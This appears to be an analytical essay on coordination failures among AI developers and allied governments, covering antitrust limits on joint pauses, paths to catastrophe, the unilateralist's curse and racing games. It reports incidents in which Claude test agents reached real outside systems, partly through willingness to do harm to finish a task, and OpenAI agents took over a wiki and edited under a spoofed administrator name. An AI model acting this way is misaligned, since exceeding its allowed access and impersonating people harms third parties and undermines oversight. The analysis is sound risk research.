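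An experiment in which students played for about €30 can't show how likely AI companies are to cooperate. The players were equals who all lost the same amount, whereas a leading AI company has much more to lose from a pause than one that is behind. The players made a single decision, while companies deal with each other for years and can ask governments to enforce a bargain. In the game, a player who gave more could make up for one who gave less. With AI, a single careless company might be enough to cause a disaster, which would make cooperation harder still. Nobody can give a range for the level of ability at which a model becomes catastrophic, let alone say that every point in that range is equally likely.

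The experiments are more useful as a test of the reasoning. Participants playing for real money responded to the width of the range of uncertainty, and talking to each other did not prevent cooperation from failing. This suggests that better measurement of dangerous abilities could help AI companies cooperate, though a modest improvement might achieve nothing if the uncertainty remained above the level at which cooperation fails.

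### Competition law

Even companies that trusted each other would have to consider whether they could legally agree to pause AI development. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output, which a joint pause closely resembles.

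In his 2026 article, Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and much larger if the companies make a formal agreement. Felstead thinks a middle option, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The firm commitments, notices and penalties for cheating that make a pause work are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

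Arguing that an agreement between companies promotes safety may not protect it under antitrust law. When a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public, the Supreme Court rejected the defence. A court might treat catastrophic AI risk differently, but a company's lawyers must consider the possibility of years of litigation and triple damages.

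On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the first part of his essay, which called for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers filed the first lawsuit over this agreement, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The subscribers argue that slowing down by agreement gives customers less for their money, but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

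Their complaint also cites *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which employees of several AI companies acknowledged intense pressure not to slow down alone. It had 1,134 signatories by 28 July, according to a copy made by akrolsmir (2026). Open statements like these are a good way to create common knowledge, but the plaintiffs are using them as evidence of a conspiracy. A few approving replies to an essay seem like weak evidence of one, but the suit may still make executives more careful about what they say to each other.

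AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they can slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown could spare the leading companies some of the cost of competing while keeping newcomers behind them. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to letting drug companies design the approval process for generic versions of their own medicines. A company can sincerely fear a catastrophe and also profit from the rules it proposes, so its sincerity doesn't tell us whether the rules are good.

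Felstead, who wants more cooperation on safety, also opposes a general exemption. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring every developer to stop at specified levels of danger, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he saw no sign that Congress would soon pass one. Amodei had asked only that the government mediate talks between the companies or "at least enable" them.

Sharing safety information should be easier to defend under antitrust law than a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and neither had to hold back a product to do it. A warning that revealed a competitor's launch date or unreleased abilities could still help companies coordinate in ways that hurt customers. But a message that test agents had reached the internet, and that other companies should check their own systems, would reveal neither, so fear of antitrust law is a poor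 reason not to send it.

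## Whether such failures could cause a catastrophe

None of the nine cases killed people on a mass scale. The highest estimate for Windscale is about 100 deaths over several decades, the Black Hawk shootdown killed 26 people, and the AI cases have caused no known deaths. These tolls are far below the thresholds used in work on catastrophic risk. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts an event as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or does comparable harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the word for harm that affects about a tenth of the world's population.

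The hazards in the nine cases were limited, and someone could usually stop the damage. A Patriot battery can destroy an aircraft but not a city, and Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours. To cause a catastrophe, a coordination failure would have to involve a much larger hazard and get past every other safeguard before anyone could correct it.

The table lists the steps in three ways such failures could cause a catastrophe. "Direct" means the step has already happened with AI or between allied forces. "By analogy" means something similar has happened in another setting or in a simulation.

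| Path | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked release | A model can help someone kill on a mass scale | Direct, but weak |
| | Each checker leaves that danger to another | By analogy |
| | The model reaches users with a gap in its safeguards | Direct |
| | Someone uses it to kill on a mass scale | Absent |
| Uncontained problem | A developer discovers dangerous behaviour | Direct |
| | It doesn't promptly warn others | Direct |
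| | Nobody has the authority to lead a response | By analogy |
| | The damage spreads faster than anyone can contain it | Absent |
| Shared false alarm | A system mistakes something harmless for an attack | Direct |
| | Allies take repeats of one alarm for confirmation | By analogy |
| | They attack a third state | By analogy |
| | It retaliates, and the war escalates | By analogy |
| | The war kills on a mass scale | Absent |

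Every step has to happen for the path to end in catastrophe. If each of four steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four happening would be about 6%.

### A release that nobody fully checked

In a reply to a critic, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic saw "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which test how much a model helps people make biological weapons. He also says the company has blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for this purpose. He was defending Anthropic's record, and doing well in a trial is a long way from making a weapon, but it would be unwise to dismiss the danger.

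The closest evidence that AI testers rely too much on one another comes from four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), one outside partner had built all the tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic had apparently relied on its partner's network without checking it. It found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Staff found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

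These incidents pass the working test for a coordination failure, because Anthropic probably would not have run the tests if it had known about the connection. But they happened during testing, so they are only an analogy for a release. The network was also only part of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes the incidents to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. The company had been less frank in a letter to Congress, later walked back, which Mowshowitz reports called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". An official who believed that would have thought a better firewall was enough to fix the problem.

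A safeguard can also fail for a long time without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's disclosures, describes an eleven-month classifier gap that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. The discovery led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". An allied institute that skipped its own biology tests because it trusted the classifier could have been wrong about its protection for most of a year.

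There is no evidence for the last step, in which someone uses such a model to kill on a mass scale. Much would depend on how the company had released the model, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall one that people have downloaded, like the Llama model in the 2024 joint tests.

### A problem that nobody has the job of stopping

In early September 2026 the public learned that OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks. On 26 May they began making some edits under an administrator's name with one letter replaced by a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months.

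An early warning from OpenAI might have led other developers to look for similar behaviour before the July incidents. It's unclear why OpenAI didn't give one, so it's also unclear whether this was a coordination failure. A warning in May would still have come too late for Anthropic's January incident.

Information did eventually get out. Anthropic told everyone affected by its four incidents, and on 30 September METR's president addressed a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covered the Hugging Face break-in and patterns across the industry. But the public hearing came two months after the break-in, too late to help contain it.

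Even a timely warning may achieve little if nobody is in charge of the response. Over Iraq, the duty to coordinate helicopter flights had passed to a colonel who did not know he had it. Similarly, an AI developer, a cloud provider and a government could each wait for one of the others to shut down a model that was copying itself. Mengesha's Scenario Response Registry is meant to reveal such gaps. For the delay to cause a catastrophe, the model would also have to spread faster than people could switch off the computers it was using, and none of the 2026 incidents came close to that.

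### A false alarm passed between allies

Air defence systems can mistake friendly aircraft for missiles, as Patriot batteries did in 2003. If allies repeated a false alarm to one another until it looked like several independent reports, as in the example of the duplicated alert, they might fire on a third state.

In 1994, 2003 and 2026 the forces under fire belonged to allies, who had good reason to believe the attack was a mistake. The United States publicly called the Kuwaiti shootdown friendly fire and did not shoot back. A non-allied state would have much less reason to accept an apology, especially if it saw several allied armies preparing to fire at once because they had all received the same alert.

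The 2025 survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had language models control eight imaginary countries. All five models they tested escalated in some way, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and were playing a game with no real lives at stake. The survey also notes that a robust AI adviser might avoid some of the misjudgements that make human conflicts worse, because it could weigh more information and state its uncertainty more accurately.

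People would have several chances to stop the escalation before it killed millions, and a limited exchange of fire seems more likely than a world war. The danger is greater if the third state has nuclear weapons and fears that the first strike is meant to destroy them.

### AI systems that share a goal

AI systems can also fail to coordinate with each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines miscoordination as agents failing to fit their actions together despite having a clear common objective. It demonstrates the problem with two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old in 2025. One had extra training on American driving rules, under which drivers move right to let an ambulance pass, and the other on an Indian convention of moving left. Another model described each traffic scene to them, and they chose what to do.

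The original models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specially trained pair failed in 31 of 40. Each set of rules works well when everyone follows it, so testing either driver only with others that follow the same rules would not have revealed the problem.

Allied armed forces could create the same problem if each trained a model on its own doctrine. Suppose two ships are defending a convoy. One navy's system always targets the nearest missile, while the other's targets the one its partner is worst placed to hit. Both might fire at the same missile and let another through. Nobody has published a test of allied military systems for this, so the evidence is by analogy.

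More capable systems should be better at coordinating because they can talk to each other and reason about what a partner will do. If their goals are identical, one can announce its plan and the others can follow it. According to the survey, miscoordination should therefore decline as AI improves, though it may persist where systems have only a fraction of a second to act or can't communicate. In a war, jamming or radio silence could easily prevent communication.

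### When the most optimistic ally decides

Suppose five companies each have a model with the same hidden danger. All five are well-meaning and would release it only if they thought it safe, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking so. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9^5, or about 59%, which leaves about a 41% chance that at least one releases the model. With ten companies, that chance would be 65%.

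Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If *N* actors can each take a harmful step, and each has an independent chance *p* of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The most optimistic actor therefore decides for everyone. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

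The 41% depends on the companies making independent mistakes, which they probably wouldn't, because they use similar tests and some of the same outside evaluators. The table shows the chance that the dangerous model gets out under different rules. In the middle row, all five companies rely on one shared judgement half the time and judge independently the rest of the time.

| The five judgements | Any one company can release | A majority must approve | All must approve |
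|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Identical half the time | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Always identical | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Correlated judgements make the danger smaller when any company can release a model by itself. They make it much larger when companies vote or have a veto, because if one company misjudges a model, the others probably will too. Allies who introduce joint approval but all use the same test lose most of its benefit.

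Giving every company a veto creates the opposite problem. If five companies judge independently and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a harmless model, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. A majority vote guards well against both releasing a dangerous model and blocking a harmless one, provided the judgements are independent.

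Actors might avoid such failures by sharing their evidence, or by asking themselves whether they would still go ahead if everyone else had judged against it. In one model, a lone actor should act whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero, but with four actors, each should wait until its estimate is one standard deviation above zero. Actors could also agree to follow a group decision. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on safety rules, and the pause held.

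Following national law helps less, because the most permissive country then decides for the rest. This is a serious problem for AI, since once one ally allows its companies to publish a model, people in all the others can download it.

Fear of a German bomb may have started Britain's atomic bomb project. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat saw that uranium might sustain a chain reaction and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared that Germany was building a bomb. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

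Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice, since much progress came from people who ignored their peers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, emphasizes this concession. But people may remember the successes better than the failures. Even if acting alone has usually worked out well, that record is little reassurance when one mistake could kill millions.

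Another reply, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, points out that actors suffer less from the unilateralist's curse if they learn from what others do. A company that sees four equally capable competitors holding back should consider that they may know of a risk it has missed. This works only if it can tell that they are holding back out of caution, which is hard because, from outside, a company that has shelved a dangerous model looks much like one that hasn't finished building it.

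### Rivalry with adversaries

Rivalry with adversaries is probably more dangerous than coordination failures among allies, and this is the main objection to worrying about allies. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) name four core risks: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and a lasting harmful order such as a global dictatorship. They rate the danger of war as high if the United States races to dominate AI or if countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. They don't treat confusion among allies as a separate risk, although a careless release would fall under misuse.

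Rivalry can make even well-coordinated allies dangerous. If a country believes that the first to build a sufficiently powerful AI could dominate the world, it has reason to skip safety work. It may also have reason to attack a rival that is about to build it first. Better understanding among the allies would not remove either incentive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing as a Prisoner's Dilemma, then argue against it because racing endangers the winner too. Their starting payoffs are on the left of each cell below. The figures on the right illustrate the argument, on the assumption that each country that races inflicts an expected loss of 1.5 on both countries through accidents or war.

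| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 → 3 | 0 → −1.5 |
| Race | 4 → 2.5 | 2 → −1 |

With the original payoffs, racing is better whatever the rival does. Once the danger is included, racing is better only if the rival races too. This turns the game into a stag hunt, in which holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the danger were smaller, the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma. So a country that underestimates the danger, or is too sure that its rival will race, may start a race that neither wanted.

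Failures among allies still matter. Rivalry leaves less time for checks, and people in a hurry are more likely to assume that somebody else has done them. The Cold War created the demand for weapons material at Windscale, but the British chose how many thermometers to put in the reactor. Allies can also correct their mistakes about each other without an adversary's consent, so doing this is worthwhile even if it removes only a small part of the total risk.

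### Delay and theft

Friction between allies can be useful. If one government insists on its own tests, a company may have to hold back a model that another government would have let through. The June export order may have helped in this way if somebody was close to finding a serious jailbreak in Fable 5.

But friction also holds up warnings and repairs. If a warning needs the approval of five agencies, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, 41% of warnings will never go out. It makes sense to keep a veto over dangerous releases but make warnings easy to send. Allies also need to know who has actually used a veto, because a government that wrongly believes its ally is blocking a model may not block it itself.

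Sharing models also gives thieves more targets. If ten institutions each held a copy of a model, and each had an independent 2% chance of losing it in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18%. Attackers already target organizations that test models. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them run public models at its expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that neither group saw anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

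This is a good reason to limit who holds copies of a model, but a weaker reason to withhold information from allies. Sharing much less than a copy could have prevented most of the failures in these cases. For example, an institute can tell its partners that it has not tested a model for biological weapons risks without giving them any access to the model.

### How much harm current models could do

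Perhaps allies can tolerate some confusion because current models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) gives this view some support. The reviewers examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, and their best guess was that the claim was right.

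The reviewers agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An allied government that had read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

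In November, with much more access to Anthropic's private data, METR examined a different danger, the chance that AI will speed up AI research so much that people lose track of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

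AISI and other companies can't easily check that conclusion, so they have to trust METR. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. This is a reasonable worry, given the race. Even the people who saw the evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

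Limited abilities were therefore a good reason for calm about the models of July 2026, but not for delaying fixes to how allies work together, which could take years while the models change every few months. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead, and that there are no settled methods for measuring it. AISI's finding in December that models are becoming harder to monitor suggests that the reassurance from limited abilities won't last.

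### Whether anyone has estimated the risk

None of the risk assessments discussed above gives a separate figure for coordination failure among allies. Barnett and Scher rate their four core risks as low, medium or high, and confusion among allies is not one of them. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to Anthropic's August report, lists the company's threat models as misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four companies but assessed the danger from AI agents inside each one.

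Grey and Segerie come closest to explaining why the figure is missing. They call coordination failure a "risk amplifier" because it makes misuse, misalignment and other dangers more likely or more severe. They use "coordination failure" broadly, and most of what they include is not specific to allies.

How much a coordination failure adds to the risk of catastrophe depends on how likely a dangerous model is in the first place. The two testers who check less carefully because each relies on the other miss 16% of flaws instead of 1%. If there is a 10% chance that a model capable of causing a catastrophe reaches them, their mistake adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of its release. If there is only a 0.1% chance, it adds 0.015 points. Nobody yet knows which of these two probabilities is closer to the truth.
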